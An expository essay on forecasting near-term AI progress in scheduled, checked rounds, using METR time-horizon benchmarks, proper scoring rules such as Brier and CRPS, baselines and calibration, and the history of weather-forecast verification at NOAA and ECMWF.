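# Repeated Forecasting and Checking of Near-Term AI Developments: Lessons from Weather and Ecology

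## What it means to forecast, check and update in rounds

Forecasting in rounds means predicting the same quantities repeatedly on a fixed schedule, checking every prediction against what happened, and using the errors to correct the method before the next round. Weather services have worked this way for decades, and ecologists adopted the practice more recently. In *The NEON Ecological Forecasting Challenge*, Thomas, Boettiger and colleagues (2023) describe a loop in which researchers issue forecasts, evaluate them with new observations, update their models and forecast again. They think this loop, which can be called the forecast-and-verify cycle, could speed up learning in many branches of ecology. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) could adopt the same routine, because several organisations already publish measurements of AI systems at short intervals. It is much less clear whether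 doing so would improve their forecasts or anyone's decisions.

A simple invented example illustrates the routine. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, contains 200 bookkeeping jobs. On 1 January 2027 the best publicly available system solves 82 of them, or 41%, and the record has been rising by about eight percentage points a quarter. A forecaster writes down that the record on 31 March will probably be close to 52%, with an 80% chance that it lies between 45% and 66%. In mid-April the benchmark's maintainers publish the figure, which is 61%. This is within her range but nine points above her central guess, and she can look into the reason while she still remembers how she arrived at that guess.

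Suppose she had written instead that AI will do most office work by 2050. Nobody could check that for more than two decades, people would then argue about what counts as "most" and "office work", and the single result would come too late to correct anything. A quarterly cycle that began in January 2027 would by then have completed about ninety rounds. A forecast that runs to 2050 can still be part of such a cycle. Harris, Taylor and White (2018), in *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices*, archived forecasts from six models that run through 2050 and planned to check them each year against new survey data. A forecast of AI in 2050 that also gives numbers for 2027 and 2028 can be shown to be wrong once the data for those years are available.

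### Fixing the target

The cycle starts with a target, the precisely defined quantity or event that the forecast is about. "AI will get better at bookkeeping" is too vague to be a target. A usable target would be the highest share of the 200 tasks in version 2 of the benchmark that any publicly available system has solved by 31 March 2027, in the maintainers' own runs, as their public table shows on 15 April. This detail prevents disputes, because maintainers replace faulty tasks and companies announce scores for systems that nobody outside can use. A forecaster whose target doesn't cover such cases can claim success almost whatever happens.

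Most near-term AI developments that one might forecast are benchmark scores, incidents or deployment metrics. Benchmark scores are the most plentiful, and one of the best known is the time horizon published by the nonprofit evaluator METR. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines it as the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI system solves half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators time human experts on most of the tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve to its successes. If t is the time a human expert needs and h is the time horizon, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t = h. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how hard a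 task the system can manage, not how long it can work unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

A question about "the METR time horizon at the end of 2026" can have more than one right answer unless it specifies which version of the measurement to use. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and their values shifted somewhat. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the enlarged set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update adds tasks that would take people far longer.

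One way to limit the effect of measurement error is to forecast the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, forecasters learn less from each round, because a doubling time is based on years of data and barely changes in a quarter.

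An incident is a reported event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside the limits its operators set. A forecast might give the number of reports a public database will add in a quarter, or the chance that at least one incident will cause a loss above a stated amount. Incidents matter more directly to decision-makers than test scores do, but the count may rise only because people report incidents more diligently.

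A deployment metric measures AI in use, such as the share of firms that use it, the hours of work it assists or the revenue it brings in. These metrics need their own forecasts because AI use has no fixed relationship to test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These multiples are imprecise because they depend on converting a general capability index to METR's scale, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error in the conversion.

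### From one forecast to the next

Once the target is fixed, the forecaster issues a probability distribution, which states how likely she thinks each possible outcome is. If she had written only "52%", the result of 61% would have shown that she was wrong, but not whether nine points was a large miss. Forecasters often leave out this uncertainty. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson, Carey and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 16 of 61 near-term water quality forecasts included any estimate of it. Forecasts can also come from human judgment instead of a computer model. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* describes Epicast, a website where members of the public drew by hand how they expected the current flu season's curve to continue. The organisers pooled the drawings at regular intervals during the season.

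Next, the forecast is time-stamped and stored where the forecaster cannot edit it. In *Iterative near-term ecological forecasting*, Dietze, Fox and colleagues recommend public archives, which prove that a forecast came before the data, let outsiders compare rival methods and show whether a whole field is improving. Without an archive, people rely on memory, and they tend to remember their correct forecasts better than their wrong ones.

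After issuing a forecast, the forecaster waits for an observation. Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it refers to, 89 days in the invented case. Latency is the delay between an event or measurement and its availability to forecasters, about two weeks in that case. Latency causes problems at both the start and the end of a round. On 1 January, the newest score in the table may describe a system from early December, so part of a three-month forecast is a guess about the present. At the end of the round, the result arrives late, and if latency exceeds the gap between rounds, the forecaster must issue the second forecast before she knows how the first one did.

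Ecologists can check their forecasts fairly quickly. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative, which hosts the challenge that Thomas and colleagues describe, passes on sensor readings within one to seven days. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it skips some models altogether. Some evidence about AI is never published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, the developer under study, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Outside forecasters cannot check their forecasts of a target that rests on such evidence.

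Once an observation is in, someone has to rule on what the outcome was, and that ruling is the resolution. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so a question that closed in February could be resolved with either the old number or the new one. The rules have to cover such cases in advance, and someone other than the forecaster should apply them so that forecasters don't judge their own forecasts.

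A score then turns the distribution and the outcome into a single number. Forecasters can compare it with the score of a baseline, which is a simple forecast such as "the trend continues" (49% in the invented case). Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the forecaster did better than simply extending last year's trend.

Forecasters need to see several results before revising their methods, because one miss proves little. Even a perfect forecaster can expect half of all outcomes to land above her median. If her medians are accurate, the chance of six outcomes in a row landing above them is 1 in 64, so such a run gives her reason to think her forecasts are too low. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent. In AI, a single new training method can raise scores for several quarters in a row, so six rounds may provide only as much information as two or three independent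 ones.

Forecasters can also revise before a question closes. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Weeks later, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of roughly 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected the longest time horizon to exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. The January forecast remains on record beside the March one, so people can learn from the difference between them.

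A fixed schedule prevents forecasters from choosing when to forecast. A forecaster who can choose will tend to forecast when the news is exciting or when she feels sure, so her record will overrepresent those times. The schedule also makes her forecast in quiet quarters, which test a method as much as dramatic ones do.

### Standing challenges, surveys, markets and scenarios

A standing challenge is an open, continuing call for forecasts of the same quantities, in one format, scored as observations arrive. Forecasting competitions have a long history in business and epidemiology, but Olsson and colleagues point out that the ecologists' challenge, unlike its predecessors, accepts new forecasts on a rolling basis and scores them continuously. Participants forecast data from the National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), a set of monitored sites across the United States. The organisers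 automatically submit their own baseline forecasts, and by September 2026 the challenge had gathered 110,080 forecasts without naming winners or paying prizes.

A one-off survey can reach far more people than repeated forecasting and can ask questions too distant or vague to score. But its respondents rarely learn how accurate they were, and the next survey may word the question differently, making the results hard to compare over time.

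Prediction markets come closer, because traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the outcome, the price serves as a probability, and every contract has to resolve. But users can't tell from the price which methods produced it. A standing challenge keeps each entrant's forecasts separate, so researchers can compare which kinds of model did well and at what lead times, as Olsson and colleagues did for lakes. A market on AI benchmarks might well produce a more accurate forecast than a challenge on a given day, but its users might still learn less about how to forecast.

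Scenarios tell a connected story of how events might unfold. The best-known one for AI, *AI 2027*, includes many numbers that readers have checked. In a thread on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while a curve associated with the scenario reached four hours by the end of 2025. More than a year later, readers' verdicts still conflict. On 9 November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's acceleration of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. Twelve days later, Naam found that the task lengths the scenario implied were more than a hundred times too long for real work at OpenAI and Google. Both may be right about the quantity they chose, but nobody had agreed beforehand which quantities would count, or how much, so the two findings can't be combined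 into an overall verdict.

### Would it work for AI?

The first argument for applying this cycle to AI is that it would give forecasters feedback. The first numerical weather forecasts were unspectacular, as Dietze and colleagues recall, and meteorologists improved them by issuing them anyway and studying the errors. People who forecast AI in 2050 can't study their errors until then. If they forecast a few dozen quantities every quarter, they would soon have many errors to learn from. Because everyone would forecast the same quantities, a minister or a company's safety staff could see whose forecasts had been accurate before trusting that person's view of the next decade.

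Such comparisons are hard to make today, even when forecasters are candid. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached about two hours and 17 minutes, and ryan_greenblatt used this slower result to revise a view of when AI will match people across the board. This is a small example of forecasting, checking and updating, but ryan_greenblatt described the original expectation as a set of arguments without a probability, so an outsider cannot score it.

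A standing record could also give early warning. If results on several targets exceed the forecasters' ranges in the same quarter, something has probably changed, and forecasters would notice years before a long-range forecast could be proved wrong. Cotra drew this kind of conclusion seven weeks after making a forecast, from little more than one model's results.

The main doubt is that feedback helps only when the next round resembles the last. The physics of the atmosphere is the same every year, but AI progress may be less steady. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found that capabilities have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to AI research probably explains most of the change. Epoch AI, a research group, also found acceleration on three metrics, but these are weighted towards programming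 and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and the speed-up may not extend much beyond those fields. People may also change the outcome by acting on a published forecast.

If a forecaster's predictions were too low in six rounds and she has learned to raise them, she will do worse if progress slows in the seventh. But a yearly survey goes out of date fastest when the pace is changing, and forecasters who checked quarterly would at least notice the change within a round or two. It is unknown how much of what forecasters learn about AI in one round still applies in the next, and this probably differs between a coding benchmark, a count of incidents and a revenue figure.

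## How forecasts are scored

A forecaster who checks her work with a bad score can learn the wrong lesson from it. Meteorologists found this out in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting trial. From March to May, usually twice a day, Finley judged whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes, and treated these judgments as forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

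| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. When an event is rare, nearly all the correct forecasts are easy predictions that it will not happen. A percentage of correct forecasts therefore means little unless it is compared with a simple baseline's score on the same cases.

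Finley did know something about tornadoes, though, since one appeared in 28% of the cases where he forecast one, against 1.8% of all cases. Gilbert tried to measure this knowledge by subtracting the hits that random forecasts would have produced (100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8), which gave Finley a score of 0.216 on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 28/51, and subtracted the share of cases without a tornado that had a false alarm, 72/2,752, which gives 0.523. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on both measures. But Finley's forecasts score more than twice as high on Peirce's measure as on Gilbert's, so the choice of score matters even among sensible ones.

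### Scoring a probability

Finley's yes-or-no format gave him no way to express a 28% chance. Once forecasters state probabilities, they need a different kind of score, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one that is still most familiar. For a yes-or-no event, its modern form is

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier's own version also counted the "no" side, which doubles every value.)

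If we read Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his average Brier score is 0.034. Forecasting 1.8% every time would have scored 0.018. Had he forecast 28% where he saw favourable conditions and 0.85% elsewhere, he would have scored 0.0153, about 14% better than the constant forecast. That score slightly overstates his skill, because he could have known those two frequencies only afterwards, but it shows that much of his poor score came from overconfidence.

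Brier worried that forecasters would play the system, stating whatever suited the score instead of what they believed. His score removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, and is wondering whether to state some other probability q. Her expected score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

which is lowest when q is 0.7. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects 0.25, and if she claims certainty, 0.30. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating her real beliefs.

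A score can easily lack this property. Suppose the organisers used the distance between p and y without squaring it. Her expected score would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls until q reaches 100%, so she would do best by forecasting 100% when she believes 70%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that a similar rule for numerical forecasts also lacks the property, despite what they call its "intuitive appeal".

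The logarithmic score is also proper:

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The 70% forecaster's log score is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. Her expected score, −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), is again lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61; at q = 0.9 it is 0.76. The Brier and log scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. If one person gave the event a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a good deal if the event is a serious accident. A person who gave it 0% has an infinite log score, which no later forecasts can offset.

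With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier and log scores can rank forecasters differently. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana that Brazil wins. One person gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second person has the better log score because they gave the actual result a higher probability. The first has the better Brier score because the Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided between the other outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that two proper scores may rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. Organisers should choose a score before the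 results come in, since otherwise they can pick the one that favours the method they like.

Prizes can undo the benefit of a proper score. If only first place counts, a forecaster in second place near the end should give more extreme probabilities than they believe and hope for luck. MacKay admits that when he was leading in his department's first football tournament with a few games to go, he protected his lead by giving more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. His remedy is to collect every forecast before the first match, which is impossible in a challenge that never ends.

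### Scoring a number

Most AI targets are numbers, such as a benchmark score or a count of incidents. The usual choice for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the result, F(x) is the stated probability that the result will be x or lower, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at or above the result and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the result be x or lower?" across every possible threshold x.

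In the invented bookkeeping example, the forecaster's central guess was 52% and the result was 61%. To keep the calculation short, we can simplify her distribution to three values: a 25% chance of 46%, a 50% chance of 52% and a 25% chance of 64%.

| Thresholds | Stated chance that the result is this low | Truth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 to 52 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25² × 6 = 0.375 |
| 52 to 61 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75² × 9 = 5.063 |
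| 61 to 64 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25² × 3 = 0.188 |

Her CRPS is about 5.6 percentage points. If she had stated only 52%, it would have been 9 points, the size of her miss. The score is in the same units as the target, so people can read it as a kind of average error and compare forecasts that include uncertainty with ones that don't. The CRPS is proper for the same reason as the Brier score. She does best at each threshold by stating her real belief, so she also does best over all of them.

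Forecasters who use a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s can calculate the CRPS without the integral. With z = (y − m)/s, Gneiting and Raftery's formula becomes s[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The log score also works for numbers, using the probability density at the result, but it gives no credit for probability placed on nearby values. This is one reason to prefer the CRPS for benchmark scores, where 60% and 61% are practically the same.

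Questions about when something will happen are hard to score because the event may not have happened by the scoring date. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) deals with this case. A simple approach is to score only the dates that have passed. If a forecaster gave a 60% chance that an AI system would pass some test by June, and none did, she scores 0.36 for that date, even though a system may still pass later.

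### Skill and the choice of baseline

Skill is how much better a forecast scores than a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts as good as the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have negative skill. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill against that baseline was 0.55.

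Forecasters can choose from several simple baselines. CAWCR's online guide *Forecast Verification* covers the two most common in meteorology, climatology (the historical average) and persistence (no change). AI forecasters should add trend continuation. The table shows how the three would have done on an invented benchmark whose record score rises by about eight points a quarter. The trend forecast here repeats the latest quarterly change.

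| Quarter | Record score | Historical average | No change | Trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | | | |
| 2 | 20 | | | |
| 3 | 27 | 16.0 | 20 | 28 |
| 4 | 36 | 19.7 | 27 | 34 |
| 5 | 43 | 23.8 | 36 | 45 |
| 6 | 52 | 27.6 | 43 | 50 |
| Average error | | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

The historical average is a hard baseline to beat for July temperatures in Seattle, because next July will resemble past ones. It is useless as a baseline for a rising series, because it lags further behind every quarter, by 11 points in the third and more than 24 in the sixth. A longer record therefore makes it worse. A forecaster whose average error is 6 points has a skill of 0.66 against the historical average, 0.25 against no change, and about −2.4 against the trend. The negative score means that extending the trend line would have been more accurate than her forecasts.

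Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the most accurate naive method should be the baseline. He also shows that a weighted mix of the historical average and a no-change forecast is more accurate than either alone, and that using this mix as the baseline lowers the measured skill of many weather forecasts. For most AI benchmarks the baseline should be trend continuation, at least until scores approach 100%, where a straight line would soon predict impossible scores. For a quantity that wanders up and down, a no-change forecast may be harder to beat. Organisers need to fix the details in advance, including how many past quarters the trend uses, since a trend fitted to two years of data will lag if progress speeds up.

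The baseline should also include uncertainty. In the bookkeeping case, the trend gave a forecast of 49%. As a single number it scores 12, and the forecaster's skill is 0.53. If we give the trend the same spread as her forecast, with values of 43, 49 and 61, it scores 7.1 and her skill drops to 0.21. More than half of her apparent advantage came from comparing a range with a single number. The ecologists' challenge likewise scores its lake forecasts by CRPS against baseline models, as Olsson and colleagues describe.

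A baseline can also be too easy to beat if it averages over different kinds of questions, so each kind needs its own. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands with different climates where nobody can predict the weather from day to day. Forecasters who know only each island's climate still appear skilful if the baseline is the average of the two. Similarly, suppose half of a set of AI questions are about whether a record will rise this quarter, which happens 90% of the time, and half are about something that happens 10% of the time. Someone who forecasts just those two rates has an expected Brier score of 0.09, against 0.25 for a constant 50%, and so has an apparent skill of 0.64 without knowing anything about the particular quarter.

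Organisers should rank people by their average scores on the same questions and report skill only as a descriptive measure, because dividing by the baseline's score can make a proper score improper. Gneiting and Raftery note, however, that for the Brier score the gain from exaggerating becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts from forecasters who were not calibrated. When they gave a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. For forecasts that give a range for a number, about four out of five results should fall inside the 80% ranges. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow.

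Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve without knowing much. Imagine 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes". Ann says 50% every time. Bea says 80% on fifty questions, of which 40 turn out "yes", and 20% on the other fifty, of which 10 turn out "yes". Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Bea's forecasts show which questions are more likely to turn out "yes". Her average Brier score is better, at 0.16 compared with Ann's 0.25.

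The gap has an exact explanation, because the average Brier score breaks into three parts:

average score = f(1 − f) − separation + miscalibration

If f is the share of "yes" outcomes, a constant forecast of f would score f(1 − f), which is 0.25 here. Separation is the average squared distance between f and the frequency of "yes" in each group of questions that received the same forecast. Bea's groups came out at 80% and 20%, each 0.3 from the f of 0.5, so her separation is 0.09. Ann has only one group, so her separation is zero. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the frequency of "yes" in each group. If Bea had sorted the questions equally well but stated 95% and 5%, miscalibration would have added 0.0225 to her score. She could correct that by moving her forecasts closer to 50%, but Ann would need to learn something about the subject to improve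 her score.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, found the same weakness in a standard check for numerical forecasts. In their simulation of 10,000 rounds, the check could not distinguish a forecaster who used everything knowable about the coming result from one who always gave the long-run distribution. They recommend preferring the calibrated forecaster whose distributions are narrowest. A forecaster may honestly give a very wide range for next year's AI progress, but a planner can do little with it.

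### How many questions it takes

A better average score may be luck. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. That is what one would see if their probabilities were always 20 points apart on events with even odds. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n. For a mean gap of 0.02 to stand out at the usual 95% level, it has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero:

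n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 385

Even then, a forecaster who really is better by 0.02 would pass the test only about half the time. To give her an 80% chance of passing, the organisers would need about 785 questions. If the two forecasters' probabilities differ by only 10 points, the standard deviation is at most 0.1, and MacKay calculates that over 100 questions a gap must exceed 0.02 to be good evidence of a difference in skill. The LessWrong post *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* likewise found that a 100-question test detects even a fairly large difference less than half the time.

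These figures already assume that both people answered the same questions. If they didn't, one may have had easier questions, and the comparison needs far more data. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI systems as forecasters, makes this point in its statistical appendix. It also notes that its own statistical tests treat the questions as independent, which may overstate the certainty of the results.

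Independence is a poor assumption for questions about AI. A single new model can raise the record on a dozen benchmarks in the same week, and a delayed model can keep all of those records lower. Many benchmarks test overlapping abilities, and some questions are nearly duplicates, such as whether METR's time horizon will pass 30 hours and whether it will pass 40. A forecaster who expects fast progress will also tend to be high on every question, so in a fast quarter she beats a more cautious colleague on nearly all of them. Fifty such wins may be no more evidence of skill than one.

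Statisticians have a correction for this, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* applies to students taught in the same group. If any two questions have a correlation of r (here, between the score differences), then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.3 this is 50/15.7, or about 3. More questions of the same kind barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3.

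At that rate, a quarterly challenge would need about 120 rounds, or thirty years, to confirm a gap of 0.02, even if the quarters were independent. A gap of 0.1 takes only 16 independent questions, or about five rounds. A challenge could therefore identify a very bad method in little more than a year, while the order of the top few forecasters might never reflect real differences in skill. More varied targets would help. If the correlation fell to 0.05, the same 50 questions would be as informative as about 14 independent ones. It also helps to ask questions on which forecasters disagree. The instructions for a question-writing AI in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) call for varied topics and questions on which two good forecasters could differ by at least 20 percentage points.

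### Judging forecasters after a disaster

Outsiders seldom look at fifty questions. They remember the person who predicted the crash. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show what goes wrong if people check forecasts only after something extreme has happened: "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared three forecasters. The perfect one knew everything predictable about each outcome, the unconditional one always stated the long-run distribution, and the extremist took the perfect forecast and added a large constant. These are their average CRPS values, where lower is better:

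| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

A forecaster who always predicts extreme outcomes scores by far the worst over all cases, but the best when only extreme outcomes are counted. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, as serious AI incidents probably are. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance every quarter that an AI system will cause a billion-dollar loss, another always gives 5%, and such a loss happens once in twenty quarters. In that quarter their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.90, and the first person will attract press attention, but over all twenty quarters their average scores are 0.77 and 0.05. Similarly, someone who always predicts stagnation will look wise if people check only after a disappointing model release.

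The remedy is to score every forecast, including those for quarters when nothing happened. Organisers who care mostly about extremes can still give them more weight, if they weight thresholds rather than outcomes. In the CRPS, for instance, they can add up the score only over thresholds above some high value. A person who keeps predicting calamity then scores badly in every quiet quarter. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster ranked first again under this weighted score, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar method for single-number forecasts. However, weighting doesn't make up for a shortage of extreme events. In most of Lerch and colleagues' experiments, the weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at distinguishing good forecasters from bad.

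## How weather services made checking routine

In 1954, the American civilian and military weather services founded the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit. It began issuing computer forecasts in 1955, using a three-level model of the atmosphere on an IBM 701, but people could still do better by hand. Forecasters couldn't use the results, according to *Our History*, a chronology by NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency. The unit had a useful model only in 1958, after simplifying the physics to a single level, improving the numerical methods, automating the analysis of current weather and replacing the computer.

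According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, running the model twice a day exposed its faults quickly. This is plausible because the staff saw each failure within a day or two. But the faster computer arrived in the same three years, and nobody tried keeping the model in the laboratory until it was ready.

### From practice forecasts to a national record

The US National Meteorological Center began forecasting rainfall amounts in 1960 and started an intensive programme to verify its forecasts the same year (Olson, Junker and Korty, 1995, *Evaluation of 33 years of quantitative precipitation forecasting at the NMC*). Forecasting the probability of rain took longer to become routine. In a trial in Philadelphia, duty forecasters practised assigning probabilities four times a day from February 1963 to January 1965 (*An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*,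 1965). In June 1965 George Cressman, a director at the US Weather Bureau, told its regional directors that nobody knew how far the science of the day could reduce forecast errors, or what level of error the public would accept. He wanted forecasters to state their uncertainty as probabilities.

A six-month trial followed, with forecasts that the public never saw. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) describes the trial in the western states. Six forecast centres and 26 local stations gave the chance that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation would fall in a station's official gauge, for five periods reaching 72 hours ahead. Forecasters chose from 13 permitted values between 0 and 100%. They calculated their own squared errors on data sheets, which they sent in every week, and the regional office returned scores every month.

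After three months, the office extended the practice to 16 more stations and passed on what it had learned from the first group. Forecasters had used high probabilities too often, and at longer lead times they should have stayed closer to the usual frequency of rain. Over the whole trial, the local forecasts scored 21% better than forecasting that frequency up to 36 hours ahead, and 6% better from 36 to 72 hours. The regional centres' guidance, which local forecasters saw before making their own forecasts, scored 14% and 3% better for the same periods. Every station in the six-month programme received scores, so the trial can't show whether the scores made anyone more accurate.

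In 1966 the national service began to verify its temperature and rain forecasts permanently. For the first eight years, staff copied forecasts and observations onto forms and then onto punched cards. By July 1975 computers collected both. *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output* (Dallavalle and Dagostaro, 2004) compares four decades of forecasts using the record for 80 stations. Local offices' forecasts for the second day had become about as accurate as their first-day forecasts were 20 years earlier.

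Researchers also used the record to argue about whether forecasts were improving. In 1982 C. S. Ramage claimed that rain forecasts had barely improved between 1966 and 1978, except in some regions in winter. Several later studies used longer stretches of the same record and found significant improvement.

Some apparent progress came from changes in measurement. Public forecasts gave the lowest temperature of the night, but the computer guidance had predicted the lowest of the calendar day. In the mid-1980s the service corrected this mismatch and also changed how it estimated the observed night-time low. Measured errors then fell for both the guidance and the human forecasters, a drop that could be mistaken for a sudden improvement in the forecasters' skill.

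### Rules for comparing centres

National centres could not compare their scores while each chose its own map, season and definition of normal weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, therefore set common rules, and in 2011 it appointed the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to coordinate the exchange of scores. According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification*, the exchange is meant to help forecasters choose between forecast products and help centres improve them.

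WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012) specifies in detail how centres check their forecasts. Centres score them daily, at every 12 hours of lead time, on a 1.5-degree grid and over fixed areas such as the tropics. They all use the same climatology, send in their scores every month and report changes to their models every year. Modern models have much finer grids, but scoring on the coarse one lets centres compare new forecasts with old ones.

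Each centre checks its forecasts against its own analysis, its best estimate of what the atmosphere was doing. This is a weakness because the analysis depends partly on the centre's previous forecast, so the same model error can appear on both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed. Centres therefore also score their forecasts against an agreed list of weather balloon stations. Even this check isn't fully independent, because WMO recommends that a centre leave out balloon readings that its own analysis has rejected as faulty.

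### One round at ECMWF

ECMWF issues its main forecasts twice a day. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes the process as it stood then. Each forecast starts from the previous one, which gives a first estimate of the weather over a 12-hour window. ECMWF compares this estimate with new observations, including readings from more than 60 satellite instruments. Large centres use about ten million observations a day. ECMWF then adjusts the estimate by data assimilation, which weights the forecast and the observations by their uncertainty. The comparison also checks the previous forecast, so ECMWF cannot produce a new forecast without measuring the errors in the last one.

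The model then runs forward ten days from the adjusted starting point. In 2015 this run used a 16 km grid. Fifty further runs on a coarser grid start from slightly different conditions, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The computation took about two and a half hours. By 2020 ECMWF had refined the main grid to 9 km and was also issuing 46-day forecasts twice a week and seven-month forecasts once a month. It stores its output in an archive that ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) describes as the world's largest collection of numerical weather prediction data.

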